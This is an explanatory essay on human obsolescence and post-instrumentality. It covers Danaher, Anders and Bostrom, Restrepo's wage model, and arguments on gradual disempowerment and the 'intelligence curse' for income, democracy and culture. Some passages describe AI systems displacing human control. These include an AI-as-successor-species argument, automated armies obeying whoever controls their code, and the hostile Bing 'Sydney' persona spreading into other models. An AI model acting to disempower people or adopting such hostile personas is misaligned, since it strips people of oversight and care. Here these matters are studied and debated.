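# Human obsolescence and post-instrumentality: what a world that no longer needs human work would require

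## What "obsolete" and "post-instrumental" mean

Human obsolescence is the condition in which human activity is no longer useful for producing what people want, whether or not people fare well in it. Post-instrumentality is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a condition in which technology can meet every practical end without human effort. The two are easily confused because both come up when people imagine machines doing nearly all the world's work, but only post-instrumentality implies that people's practical needs are met. A person who is of no use to any employer, customer or state may go hungry, but nobody would in Bostrom's condition, because technology would provide food.

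The difference matters because people have so far relied on being useful to one another. Most households get their income from work, and workers can withhold their labor when they want better terms or a say in government. People make the songs and stories that others hear. Work and care give people reasons to get up in the morning, and help determine who answers for a decision and whom others respect. These goods are distinct from usefulness, but nearly everyone gets them by being useful. If human work were no longer needed, people would have to get each of them in some other way or go without.

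### Obsolescence as lost usefulness

John Danaher's 2022 philosophy article *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence* defines obsolescence as "the state of no longer being useful or used" and treats it as always relative to some goal. A thirty-year-old computer may still run its word processor and calculator perfectly well, but it is obsolete because newer machines serve its owner's goals better and the software and networks around it have changed. Danaher applies the same idea to people. A person becomes obsolete, relative to a given standard, when their capacities no longer meet what the surrounding society requires.

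That can happen because the person declines through accident, illness or age, or because the standards shift, as they have for a Catholic priest in a country where the Church has lost influence. It can also happen because a rival gets better, which is mostly how automation works. Danaher's example is the "human computers", people who did arithmetic in their heads or on paper for scientific and military research. They were still as good at arithmetic as before, but digital machines raised the expected performance beyond anything a person could match, so nobody had much reason to train more of them.

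A few years earlier, Danaher had made the claim more forcefully in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), which opens with the words "Human obsolescence is imminent." In an interview for the FUTURES Podcast at the time of the book's launch, *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, Danaher admitted to some rhetorical exaggeration and explained that people are becoming less useful for making changes in the world, in one domain after another. Their activities will become less significant, though they will not die out or cease to matter to the future. Farming is the obvious example. In most European countries it employed more than half of working people about a century ago, and it now employs fewer than 5 percent. The book itself is optimistic and compares two utopias that people might build once they are free of paid work.

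Other people use the word in a grimmer sense. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, maps a chain of argument in which people stop contributing anything unique, become a biological bottleneck, and give way to AI as the successor species. The study counts seven such chains from six speakers. They concern which kind of being will dominate the Earth, whereas Danaher's claim is about what people are good for, and people could live on in comfort for as long as they like even if he is right.

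Danaher distinguishes narrow obsolescence, in one skill or a few, from general obsolescence, in nearly everything a person can do. Danaher doubts that whole populations could become generally obsolete, because people have no fixed list of purposes that could run out and because some activities are valuable apart from their results. Machines have long outplayed everyone at chess, so people are strictly speaking obsolete as chess players, but human tournaments are still popular and players work hard to improve.

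The argument is sound for chess but does not settle much about production, because a population could play excellent chess and still be of no use for making food, medicine, software or films. Danaher comes close to granting this when he allows that a society committed to the work ethic might not find new roles for people fast enough, which would leave some of them generally obsolescent for all practical purposes. Marxist writers call such people "surplus populations", meaning people capitalist production does not need.

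### Anders and shame before the product

In an older sense that has little to do with jobs, people are obsolete because their own products have outgrown them. Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German-Jewish critic of technology, set out this view in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), first published in English in 2025 as *The Obsolescence of the Human*, translated by Christopher John Müller. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, explains its central idea, the "Promethean gap", which is that human powers of production have raced ahead while imagination, feeling and conscience have stayed roughly where they were. Anders's main example was the hydrogen bomb. People can build one, but they cannot adequately picture what it would do or mourn as many people as it would kill. The same gap separates the manufactured device from the human body, which is poorly suited to the machines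 it has to serve.

One symptom is what Anders called Promethean shame. Grigenti, in *Günther Anders*, describes it as the shame people feel at the embarrassingly high quality of the objects they have made themselves. According to an essay from the Hannah Arendt Center, they are ashamed of having been born instead of made. A body that falls ill and dies looks badly designed beside a device with interchangeable parts. Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) reproduces a passage, chosen by the technology writer Nicholas Carr, in which Anders imagines a person encountering a working computing machine for the first time. The person feels no pride in belonging to the species that built it. Anders wrote that the machine "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame". Carr finds this line very apt for generative AI.

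Readers of Anders disagree about where the shame comes from. Public Discourse (2026), reviewing the translation, says people feel it because they know they are persons but find that their technology, chiefly nuclear weapons in Anders's day, has reduced them to things. Dawsey, writing for a socialist readership, objects that Anders blames mechanisation for what capitalism may have done.

On either reading, people can be obsolete without losing their jobs. Anders wrote in the mid-1950s, a time of unexpected prosperity in the capitalist world, and the workers in his book have jobs but long for bodies that could keep up with the machines. A translator with plenty of work might feel Promethean shame on reading a machine's version of a difficult page, and one with no work might feel none. Anders was describing an experience of inferiority, whereas Danaher's definition concerns usefulness and can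 apply to people who have never thought about theirs.

### The post-instrumental condition

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives and that people develop it safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it brings. Human labour then becomes obsolete, and people reach "post-instrumentality", a condition in which their efforts serve no practical need. Because it assumes this good outcome, "post-instrumental" is a far more demanding term than "obsolete".

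Post-instrumentality also extends beyond paid work. In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compared the practical necessities of life to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. People have to earn money to pay the rent and brush their teeth to keep their mouths healthy. Everyone who has ever lived has had constraints like these, and it is unclear what shape a life would keep without them.

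Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* distinguishes two degrees to which human effort might become unnecessary, as Hammerton (2024) explains in a review. Under shallow redundancy, machines do virtually all paid work, but human effort still matters elsewhere. People without jobs would still have to run to get fit, study to learn Greek, and care for their own sick children. Under deep redundancy, those reasons for effort disappear too. Bostrom imagines tiny robots that condition the body during sleep, and AI-directed brain editing that provides knowledge and skills without study. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left* describes two similar scenarios, one in which AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost, and a more radical one in which it is better than humans even at parenting. The Independent quotes Bostrom's remark that parents who insisted on raising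 a child themselves might be "slightly harming" the child.

Parenting is an awkward example because many people would say they do not raise children as a means to anything. According to Arena Magazine, Bostrom argues that much of what people call intrinsically valuable has a large practical component, and that it loses its appeal once their presence no longer helps. A father who reads to his daughter enjoys the reading, but he also believes that it does her good. If a machine did her more good, he would lose that second reason for reading to her, though he would still enjoy it.

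A society could approach the limit of "no practical purpose" without quite reaching it. Parents value a child's drawing because their child drew it. Some traditions would lapse if robots performed the rites. Bostrom accepts such exceptions. He uses some of them, along with games and other goals taken on for their own sake, to answer the worry that life would lose its purpose.

Human effort can become pointless while some human wants remain unsatisfied, as long as more effort would not help satisfy them. Two billionaires cannot both own the longest yacht, however rich the world becomes, and in Bostrom's account each may go on wanting a longer one. Neither could get it by taking a job, since AI would do any job better and for less.

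### Four cases and one translator

Obsolescence means that production no longer needs people, while post-instrumentality means that no practical end requires their effort. Post-instrumentality implies obsolescence in production, because making goods and services is a practical end. But people could be obsolete without being post-instrumental. Machines might outdo them at everything that anyone pays for, and if the machines' owners felt no obligation to feed them, people would still need their own effort to get food. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, David Duvenaud, who holds a chair in technology and society there, gives a warning of this kind. AI could quietly outcompete people in every corner of society, with no sudden takeover. Nothing in that process would ensure that anyone looked after the people it displaced.

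Two questions sort the possibilities. Does human effort still change what the economy produces? And are human interests served?

| | Human interests served | Human interests not served |
|---|---|---|
| **Effort changes output** | A skilled worker with good pay and free weekends | A medieval peasant who labours from dawn to dusk and stays poor |
| **Effort does not change output** | A person with a secure income whose old job machines now do | A person with no income whose old job machines now do |

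The peasant shows that usefulness has never guaranteed a good life. In Danaher's harsher example, a fit young man in Nazi Germany was very useful to the regime's military aims, and would have been better off if he had not been. Someone too old or frail to fight might have had more freedom to live decently, as long as the regime left them alone, which in many cases it did not.

Suppose a translator makes a living from contracts, manuals and the occasional novel, and machines come to translate all of these better. Publishers and law firms stop hiring the translator, who, like the human computers, is still as able as before.

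In a world without support, the translator is obsolete in production and in serious trouble, because the rent is still due. Danaher lists factors that would make the loss easier or harder to bear: how fast the change came, whether the translator can retrain, and whether the surrounding society can find another outlet for the same talents. If none of these helps, the translator's effort still matters enormously, though no longer to any client. The translator is very far from post-instrumental, since growing vegetables, queuing at a food bank or persuading a cousin to lend a room may decide whether the translator eats this week.

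With a secure income, the translator no longer worries about rent and groceries. The clients still do not call, so the translator's place in production is the same as in the world without support. But somebody, presumably a government, now provides an income that does not depend on work. Danaher names two things that people lose with their work, income and meaning, and the payment replaces the income. Plenty of ordinary effort is still useful. The translator would need months of study to learn Portuguese, a neglected back will still hurt, and a teenage son still needs talking to. This is shallow redundancy, and a comfortably retired person today lives in something like it.

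In a post-instrumental world, people no longer need to do any practical task. A translator can learn Portuguese overnight and keep a healthy back without effort, and a machine knows better than the translator what to say to the translator's son. The translator may still put an old family letter into English because a grandmother wants her own grandchild to do it. A machine could produce the English text, but it could not meet that wish.

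The secure income and the post-instrumental world share a box in the table because in both, machines do the production and the translator's needs are met. They differ in whether the translator's own life outside production still requires effort. Much of the confusion over the two terms comes from asking only whether production requires human effort. A guaranteed income can make obsolescence bearable, but it does nothing to bring about post-instrumentality. That would take far more powerful technology, which would not by itself guarantee the translator an income.

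### Able, cheaper, and unwanted

"Machines will replace translators" can mean at least three things: machines can do the work, they do it more cheaply than people, or nobody wants a person to do it any more, which is the only one of the three that makes translators obsolete.

Suppose the translator charges 40 dollars a page and a machine produces an equally good page for 60 dollars' worth of computing. The translator keeps the job because the machine costs more. Now suppose the machine's cost falls to one cent a page while its quality stays the same. The translator can cut the fee, but the lowest fee that still covers food and lodging is well above one cent a page, so the translator loses the job.

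Even then, some customers may want a person. An article from the Prindle Institute contrasts caring only about the product with caring about how somebody made it. Most patients would rather have their medicine measured precisely by a machine than mixed by hand. But Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, remarks that a wedding speaker who let an AI write the whole speech would have failed the couple in some way, however good the speech. Chess spectators also still turn up to watch people, although they could watch stronger play between two programs. Nobody knows how large this demand could grow. Bostrom expects something close to full unemployment if AI succeeds, and treats the demand for human makers as an exception.

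People can also be unwanted for work that they do perfectly well. Danaher calls this perceived obsolescence, and its typical victims are old and disabled workers whom employers wrongly assume to be no longer capable. Automation could add to their number. An employer who hears that machines can now translate, for example, may stop hiring translators before checking how well the machines do it. Where machines really are better, public disapproval of human work may lead to laws against it. Danaher suggests that if driverless cars prove much safer than human drivers, people may come to see driving oneself much as they see drink-driving. Human driving would then be unwelcome even from people who did it for pleasure and at their own expense.

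### From Keynes's forecast to 2026

The best-known forecast of a world with little work came from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that within a century people would be four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom estimated that working time has actually fallen by perhaps a quarter. People took part of their new wealth as leisure, in the form of longer schooling, free weekends, parental leave and longer retirements. They spent most of it on consumption, including a lot on positional goods, whose value depends on having more or better than the neighbours.

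The record suggests that people kept working because they wanted more and because their own work was the way to get it. Keynes misjudged how much they would want. Automation of the kind Bostrom describes would remove the second reason, since people might want as much as ever but find that working no longer helped them get it. The failure of Keynes's 1930 forecast is therefore good evidence that rising wealth alone does not make people stop working, but weak evidence about whether they would still find work to do once machines were very capable.

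In 2019 Danaher could still describe workplace AI as a set of narrow tools, each good at a particular function. A law firm might hand over document review and some legal research, and its lawyers would spend more time with clients and in court. Danaher already doubted that workers could keep shifting to other tasks indefinitely, because training a person for the workplace takes twenty or thirty years, and machines might learn the remaining tasks sooner. The tools have since become much more general. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (July 2026), which distinguishes the obsolescence of tasks from that of skills and of the practices that form people, lists what generative systems can do: draft, summarise, translate, code, tutor, classify, plan and monitor. They sometimes do these things badly, but the list covers a large part of what office workers do all day, including the whole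 of a translator's job.

Employment has changed much less. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found signs that AI was already displacing people from entry-level jobs, which is narrow obsolescence at the start of certain careers. Danaher suggests the share of adults who do not work for a living as a rough measure of the wider change. That share was about 30 to 40 percent in most of Western Europe around 2019, and Danaher would consider the world radically different once it passed half. A high share would not prove that machines were the cause, since it also includes students, retired people and those who look after a home.

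Neither condition holds at the end of 2026. Most production still depends on people at some point, if only to decide what to make, move and repair things, or care for the sick, and most households still live on what their members earn. Post-instrumentality is even further off. For example, anyone who wants to speak Portuguese still has to study it, because no drug or device can yet teach someone a language overnight.

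## How income and political power depend on being needed

A publisher pays a translator because the translation sells. The translator spends the fee on rent and groceries and pays tax on it, so a landlord, a grocer and the finance ministry all benefit when the translator keeps earning. None of them has to care about the translator for this to work. If the country's translators strike, publishers lose money and have a reason to negotiate.

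In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the same dependence across whole societies. For over a century, about 60 percent of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of that output. Most people can buy things because they work, and what they buy determines much of what firms make. The paper distinguishes the influence people exert on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, from the influence they have because farms, offices and armies cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the unintended kind matters more. It is also easier to overlook, since nobody has seen a society without it.

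Governments depend on their people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence pushed rulers towards public schooling and wider political rights, because a modern economy needs educated workers and a mass army needs soldiers with some reason to fight. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Drago and Laine (2025) give a much older example in *The Intelligence Curse*. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and they held power. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, so massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

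But being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold their work. Plantation owners depended heavily on the people they enslaved, who got neither wages nor votes. Laws, unions and rival employers have all helped people withhold work. Machines could remove this leverage even if the laws stayed in force, because a strike does little harm to an employer who can replace the strikers with machines by the next morning.

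### Comparative advantage and the two-dollar hour

Economists have a standard answer to the fear that machines will leave people nothing to do, the principle of comparative advantage. It goes back to David Ricardo and holds that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose an hour of machine time yields either 100 units of drug research or 10 pages of translation, while an hour of a translator's time yields 1 unit of research or 5 pages. The machine is better at both, but each page it translates means 10 fewer units of research, while each page the translator produces means only a fifth of a unit less. It therefore makes sense to leave some pages to the translator and keep the machine on research. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a popular version of this argument in which people are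 to AI as ants are to people. Even then there might be something to trade, because computing power used for one job is not available for another.

Comparative advantage would still leave people with work, but that work could pay very little. Suppose a translator finishes five pages in an hour and a machine takes half an hour. If machine time rents for $4 an hour, the machine can do the translator's hour of work for $2, so no buyer will pay the translator more than that. A translator who accepts $1.90 an hour gets the job and saves the buyer ten cents.

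The ceiling on the translator's wage rises and falls with the price of computing. If machine time falls to 40 cents an hour, the most the translator can charge is 20 cents. If drug companies want so much computing that they bid machine time up to $40, the ceiling rises to $20, though the translator works no better or harder. The wage would fall below the ceiling if a thousand translators competed for a hundred jobs.

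Whether a person could live on the $2 depends on what food and housing cost. Cheap machine labour would make many goods cheaper, but the economist Anton Korinek points out that food takes a lot of energy to produce, and he expects wages to fall faster than energy prices. Drago and Laine cite Matthew Barnett's guess that wages have about a one in three chance of crashing below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. These are one forecaster's rough numbers, but they suggest that people could keep their jobs and still earn too little to live on.

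### Work that people want from people

The ceiling on wages applies only to work that computing can replace. Someone who wants a human being to sit with a dying father cannot buy that from a data centre. The price of an hour of such work depends on how much people want it and how many others offer it, and only indirectly on the price of chips.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that this exception for work people prefer a human to do covers much. Probably few people would keep a sick child away from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. Restrepo treats such work as replaceable at a very high computing cost, so the limit on its wages is higher but still exists. His view is persuasive for medicine, but less so for a funeral or a live concert.

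People who would pay for human company also need an income. Musicians, nurses and priests could pay one another, but they would eventually have to buy food and electricity from producers who may want none of their services. Income therefore has to come from outside the group, either from people who own productive machines or from a government. Drago and Laine argue that parents may still want human teachers, but a government that no longer profits from an educated workforce has less reason to fund schools.

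### Restrepo's model

Restrepo builds the ceiling into a model of a whole economy, which depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that every kind of valuable work, including physical work done through robots, can eventually be done with a finite amount of computing. The second is that the total stock of computing, though limited at any moment, keeps growing without bound. Restrepo also assumes that markets are competitive, so workers and owners of computing each earn what they add to output.

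The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

X = L + Q/α

where L is hours of human work, Q is the computing devoted to the task, and α is the computing needed to match one human hour. If α is 50, then 100 units of computing do as much as two people working for an hour.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands or becomes enormously expensive, but it can grow while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed. Producing food and energy, moving goods, doing science and keeping order are probably bottlenecks. Arts and crafts, hospitality, design and customer support are probably supplementary, and Restrepo suspects academic economics is too.

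The main result is that computing eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage seems to imply that people and machines should each specialise. Suppose people did all the deliveries and machines did everything else. As computing kept doubling, factories would turn out more and more goods while the number of deliveries stayed the same. An extra unit of computing would soon be worth more in delivery than anywhere else, so somebody would use it there. People could still deliver alongside the machines, at a wage equal to the cost of the computing they save.

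Where all work is a bottleneck, output settles into a simple form:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is now all the computing in the economy, H is the computing it would take to reproduce everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. At this stage, people and machines stop multiplying each other's value and their contributions simply add up, so output is A × (Q + H). If A is 1 and H is 60, then 40 units of computing give an output of 100, of which workers receive 60, or 60 percent. With 5,940 units, output is 6,000 and workers still receive 60, or 1 percent.

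Wages in this model stay above zero but stop rising with output, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Supplementary work doesn't prevent this, because it is left to people only when their pay is too low to make using computing for it worthwhile. Restrepo gives estimates of computing speed in operations per second. A human brain may manage between 10^16 and 10^18, all the world's computers together about 10^21, and the computers of the far future perhaps 10^54. Eight billion brains at the top of that range are still several million times faster than today's computers combined, but their total would be a negligible fraction of 10^54.

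Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn their old income. In an efficient market no such rearrangement can raise output, so workers must already be earning at least that much. The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce things. If the zone also needs land and energy, its workers have to outbid the machine economy for them. Restrepo answers that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own the land too. But not everyone owns land, and a tenant who lives on wages does not benefit from higher rents. Even the original result covers only total wages, so translators could lose income while surgeons gained.

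Stiefenhofer (2025), in *The Future of Work and Capital*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that the wage falls to zero as AI capital grows. The paper's own equation does not support this, because in it extra AI capital never lowers what an additional hour of human work adds to output, and usually raises it. Labour's share of income does go to zero in both models if machines substitute easily for people.

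### Scarce computing, scarce methods and a misleading boom

In Restrepo's model, the way automation affects workers along the way depends on whether computing or methods for automating tasks are scarce. If firms know how to automate a task but computing is too expensive, they wait. Workers then move gradually out of the tasks that take the least computing, total wages rise throughout, and each person's pay changes without sudden jumps, though with some temporary dips. If computing is plentiful but methods are scarce, each new method spreads at once, and employment in the task drops overnight. People whose skills still resist automation earn a large premium, which they lose suddenly when a method for their last remaining task arrives.

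Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to the paper, call its predictions striking and note that they concern a world with both human-level AI and abundant computing. The predictions describe where such an economy ends up and are not a wage forecast for the next few years.

Korinek describes economic history as a series of bottlenecks. For most of history, land was scarce and workers were easy to replace, so landowners held the power and most people lived near subsistence. Industrialisation made labour scarce, and living standards in rich countries rose roughly twentyfold over about two and a half centuries. If a firm can add AI workers by building another server farm, labour stops being scarce and competition pulls wages towards the cost of the machines. In simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Drago and Laine reproduce, wages rise at first because machines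 make the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete. In one run, they collapse when around 80 percent of tasks are automated.

Such a fall could still leave wages above their starting point, as Restrepo's result requires, or take them below it if land or energy ran short. Either way, good wages in the early stages would be a poor guide to later wages. A government that waited for pay to drop before acting might have very little time left.

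### A smaller share of a much larger output

If output rises from 1 to 10 while labour's share falls from 60 percent to 1 percent, labour income drops from 0.6 to 0.1, so workers lose five sixths of their earnings in a society ten times as rich. (Restrepo's guarantee on total wages would rule this out, so the example assumes that something else, such as land, is also scarce.) A transfer of 5 percent of output, or 0.5, would bring their income back to 0.6. Rich countries already collect several times that share of output in tax.

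If human work were no longer needed, there would be enough for everyone, but people would lack a claim to a share of it. Workers have a claim to wages that no law has to create, because an employer who stops paying them loses their work. A government that stops making transfer payments saves money, so only the law, the conscience of officials and whatever trouble the recipients can cause keep it paying.

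The transfer also restores only the old standard of living. People would have 6 percent of output, down from 60, and restoring their old share would take a transfer of 59 percent. The smaller share matters for things that stay scarce however rich the world gets, such as land in a pleasant place or a minister's attention, though it may not matter for bread or medicine. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but decide less and less. Absolute disempowerment would mean people struggled to get even necessities, because machine industries outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

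The familiar objection that companies need customers, and so could not let everyone go poor, applies only to some companies. Drago and Laine expect café chains to fail while landlords and energy companies do better than ever by serving AI firms, governments and a few very rich people. Korinek agrees that an economy could in principle run without human buyers.

### Oil states

Drago and Laine name the danger after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil revenue, in what political scientists call a rentier state, needs wells, roads, ports and guards. It earns little from teaching its people to read, and it doesn't need to tax them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would face similar incentives, except that machines could eventually replace the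 guards too.

Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold when governments begin to rely on revenue from AI the way Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil brings in about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent in the average OECD country in 2022.

Kulveit and colleagues use the same comparison and extend it from taxes to force and law. Soldiers and police come from the population, so a ruler who treats it too badly risks losing their loyalty, and any of them can refuse an order. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would remove both limits and might let a state stop a protest before it began. Courts and ministries could come to rely on AI-drafted rules that no citizen can understand unaided. Nobody has to plan any of this, because a country that insisted on human soldiers and officials might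 fall behind one that did not.

Not all oil states fit the idea of a resource "curse", and rulers with the same incentive to neglect their people have treated them very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

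Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers provide welfare to keep the peace when they face a credible threat of revolt. If they are right, Oman's example offers little reassurance about AI, because a ruler with machines that reliably follow orders has less reason to fear revolt. Drago and Laine add that once the threat has passed, a regime can withdraw any concessions it made.

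Norway supports a more hopeful reading. It was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil, and its citizens have benefited greatly. Masi and Ricciuti, also cited in *The Intelligence Curse*, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Many of the countries where AI income is likely to arise first are more like Norway in this respect than like Equatorial Guinea. But Norway's government has always needed Norwegians as soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, so its record cannot show what its institutions would do without that need.

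*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while some essential job still required people, those workers could keep a great deal of bargaining power, though they might not use it to help everyone else.

### Basic income and ownership

A basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, is the obvious way to deliver the missing 5 percent. Trials of cash payments can show how recipients live on the money, but not whether a government would keep paying people it had no use for. Kulveit and colleagues think the payment could make matters worse. Taxpayers have some hold over a government because it depends on their taxes. If citizens depend on government payments, the government has a hold over them, and a ministry could threaten to stop paying people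 who cause trouble.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, raises another worry in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. People who create their own wealth lose little when a neighbour succeeds, but if everyone lived on a fixed pot of public money, they would compete for shares of it, and each group would gain by arguing that another group's way of life deserves less. Duvenaud concedes that people might instead combine to demand a bigger pot.

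For a basic income to last, ministers should have as little control as possible over the amount and who receives it. A fixed percentage of output would be safer than a sum of money, which could lose value relative to land and energy. The tax would need to reach AI companies wherever they moved, which would require agreement between countries, since each would be tempted to attract them with lower rates. Even then, Drago and Laine doubt that governments would extend the payment to foreigners, and most of the world's people live in countries without a leading AI company.

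Ownership seems more secure. If people own the machines, they receive the profits and don't depend on anyone's generosity. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Norway's oil fund, for example, is worth over $300,000 for each inhabitant. At a yield of 3 percent, it would pay everyone about $9,000 a year. But a public fund is only as safe as the government that runs it. Private shares are harder for a government to divert, but a poor owner can sell them in a bad month and have nothing afterwards.

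Duvenaud answered Wiblin's case for ownership with the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution. They could see the factories going up, but most of the new wealth still went to other people. They kept their estates, which became a small part of a much larger economy. The example suggests that a one-time gift of shares in today's AI companies would not be enough, because the fortunes of 2050 may come from firms that do not exist yet. Broad ownership would have to include an automatic stake in new companies and begin while most people still have wages to save from.

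### Courts, votes and loyal machines

Shares and land are worth having only if somebody enforces the owner's rights. One reason to expect enforcement is that AI companies and rich investors need contracts and title deeds too. Another is that keeping people comfortable would cost very little in an economy hundreds of times larger. Duvenaud admits having no conclusive argument against the possibility that people could draw a small rent forever. The fear is that growth will later make some basic resource scarce again. A family living quietly on an acre of land would then be using space and energy that could run millions of digital minds, and others might come to see that as selfish. Courts can also protect large owners very well while neglecting small ones. Property rights would last only if judges and police had something to lose when a person of no economic importance lost a home.

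Votes look like the best protection, since a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter works. Pensioners have no labour to withhold, yet few democratic governments dare to cut their pensions. But workers fund those pensions through their taxes, and they expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows how well votes would protect people if no one in the electorate had labour to withhold.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue while ministers, advised by machines they could not check, passed laws they did not understand. Duvenaud expects competition between countries to constrain whichever party wins, so voters might repeatedly choose the candidate who promises to keep people in charge and never get the policy. Duvenaud also expects a crackdown on protest, because a state that can tolerate occasional roadblocks by people with jobs might not survive them from the 30 or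 40 percent of the population with nothing else to do. Wiblin pointed out that people who can threaten the state in this way still have some power. Duvenaud replied that this power is what would provoke the crackdown.

The power of the vote depends above all on the people or machines with weapons obeying the result. A general who wants to ignore an election today has to persuade thousands of soldiers to go along. In an automated army, a few lines of code might determine whose commands the weapons accept. Voters would keep their power only if no single office could change that code, and if enough people held posts where refusing an unlawful order would make a difference.

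The remaining proposal is to give everyone an AI system that acts for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. Drago and Laine go further and imagine an economy of agents, each trained closely on one person's judgement, taste and local knowledge. The agent would earn income for its owner, and the state would tax the owner as it would a worker. They would also forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards, so that ownership and control always ultimately rest with a human.

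This would work best if the owner's knowledge added something that general models lacked, such as the translator's feel for one region's dialect. Once general models learned the dialect, the translator's agent would be selling the same thing as everyone else's, and its earnings would fall towards the cost of the computing it ran on. The owner's income would then depend on how much computing they owned, which leads back to the problem of broad ownership. Price could also be an obstacle. Drago and Laine describe a case in which a system costs about $20,000 a year, cheap enough for a company to replace an employee with it but too expensive for most employees to buy. An agent is also no more loyal to its owner than the company that trains and hosts it. Drago co-founded a firm, Workshop Labs, to build models that answer to individual users. The firm has since joined another AI company, Thinking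 Machines, according to *Luke Drago*, a profile from the AI safety research programme MATS.

These protections depend on one another. Owning shares protects people only if courts enforce their ownership, and courts can do that only if the government respects them. The government does so partly because voters can remove it, which works only while the security forces accept election results. At present, all of this depends on people's labour. Drago and Laine therefore want to keep people useful for as long as possible by building tools that make workers more productive rather than systems that replace them. They accept that this is temporary, and want people to use the time to acquire property and strengthen democratic institutions. The order seems to matter a great deal. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. Russia sold state property rapidly in the 1990s, before it had strong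 institutions, and a few oligarchs ended up with most of it.

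## Who shapes culture when machines make most of it

Votes and shares are useful only to people who have some idea what to do with them, and people get that idea from the songs, stories, arguments and lessons they grew up with. Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs and habits as well as art. Until recently, people made nearly all culture for one another.

Culture works in three repeating steps. Someone makes a thing, such as a song, a recipe or a proof. Other people select from what has been made, as when an editor accepts one manuscript in a hundred or a listener skips a song. Then parents, teachers and friends pass on what survives to the people who will make the next things. Suppose an editor picks a Portuguese novel and a translator puts it into English. A critic praises it, and twenty years later a teacher reads it with a class that includes a future novelist.

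If machines take over only the making of culture, a program translates a book into English, and the human translator loses the fee and any say in how the book sounds. An editor can still reject a lifeless translation, and a teacher can still leave it off the syllabus.

Culture changes more when machines also select which works reach people. A recommendation system already determines which few of a shop's books a customer sees first, and a model can edit manuscripts or write reviews. Readers then choose from a list that no person made, and writers learn to write what the system tends to select. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the way people who post online already cater to the quirks of recommendation algorithms.

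Machines can also take over the job of passing on culture. A child might learn to read from an AI tutor and discuss novels with an AI companion. Kulveit and colleagues see a strong pull towards machines, even where a single conversation is worse than one with a friend, because machines can supply limitless patience and affection, which people rarely get from one another. The child's taste would then come partly from machines, and would later help decide what counts as a good book. Readers brought up by machines might have little to compare a machine's novel with, so they might be less likely to find it hollow than readers brought up by people.

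### Culture without human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the study of cultural evolution, in which ideas and practices compete and spread somewhat as genes do. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, like a good recipe or a fair way of settling quarrels. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses or by force. Until now both kinds have needed people to carry them, which roughly limited the harm they could do. A community that adopted a ruinous practice tended to shrink or lose out to its neighbours, and the practice declined with it. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that forbade sex, have almost died out.

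An idea that AI systems can record, select and repeat to one another no longer depends on the health of any human community. The ideas that spread may then be those that machines can easily process and reproduce. An ideology hostile to people could persist and do more damage than any has so far, because it would not need living believers to survive.

The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about them, and those texts ended up in the training data of later models. Unrelated systems, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, would take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm. The example is weak evidence for a culture that runs without people, because Sydney spread mainly through people, who presumably found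 it funny or creepy. But it does suggest that a pattern can persist in machines without anyone intending to pass it on.

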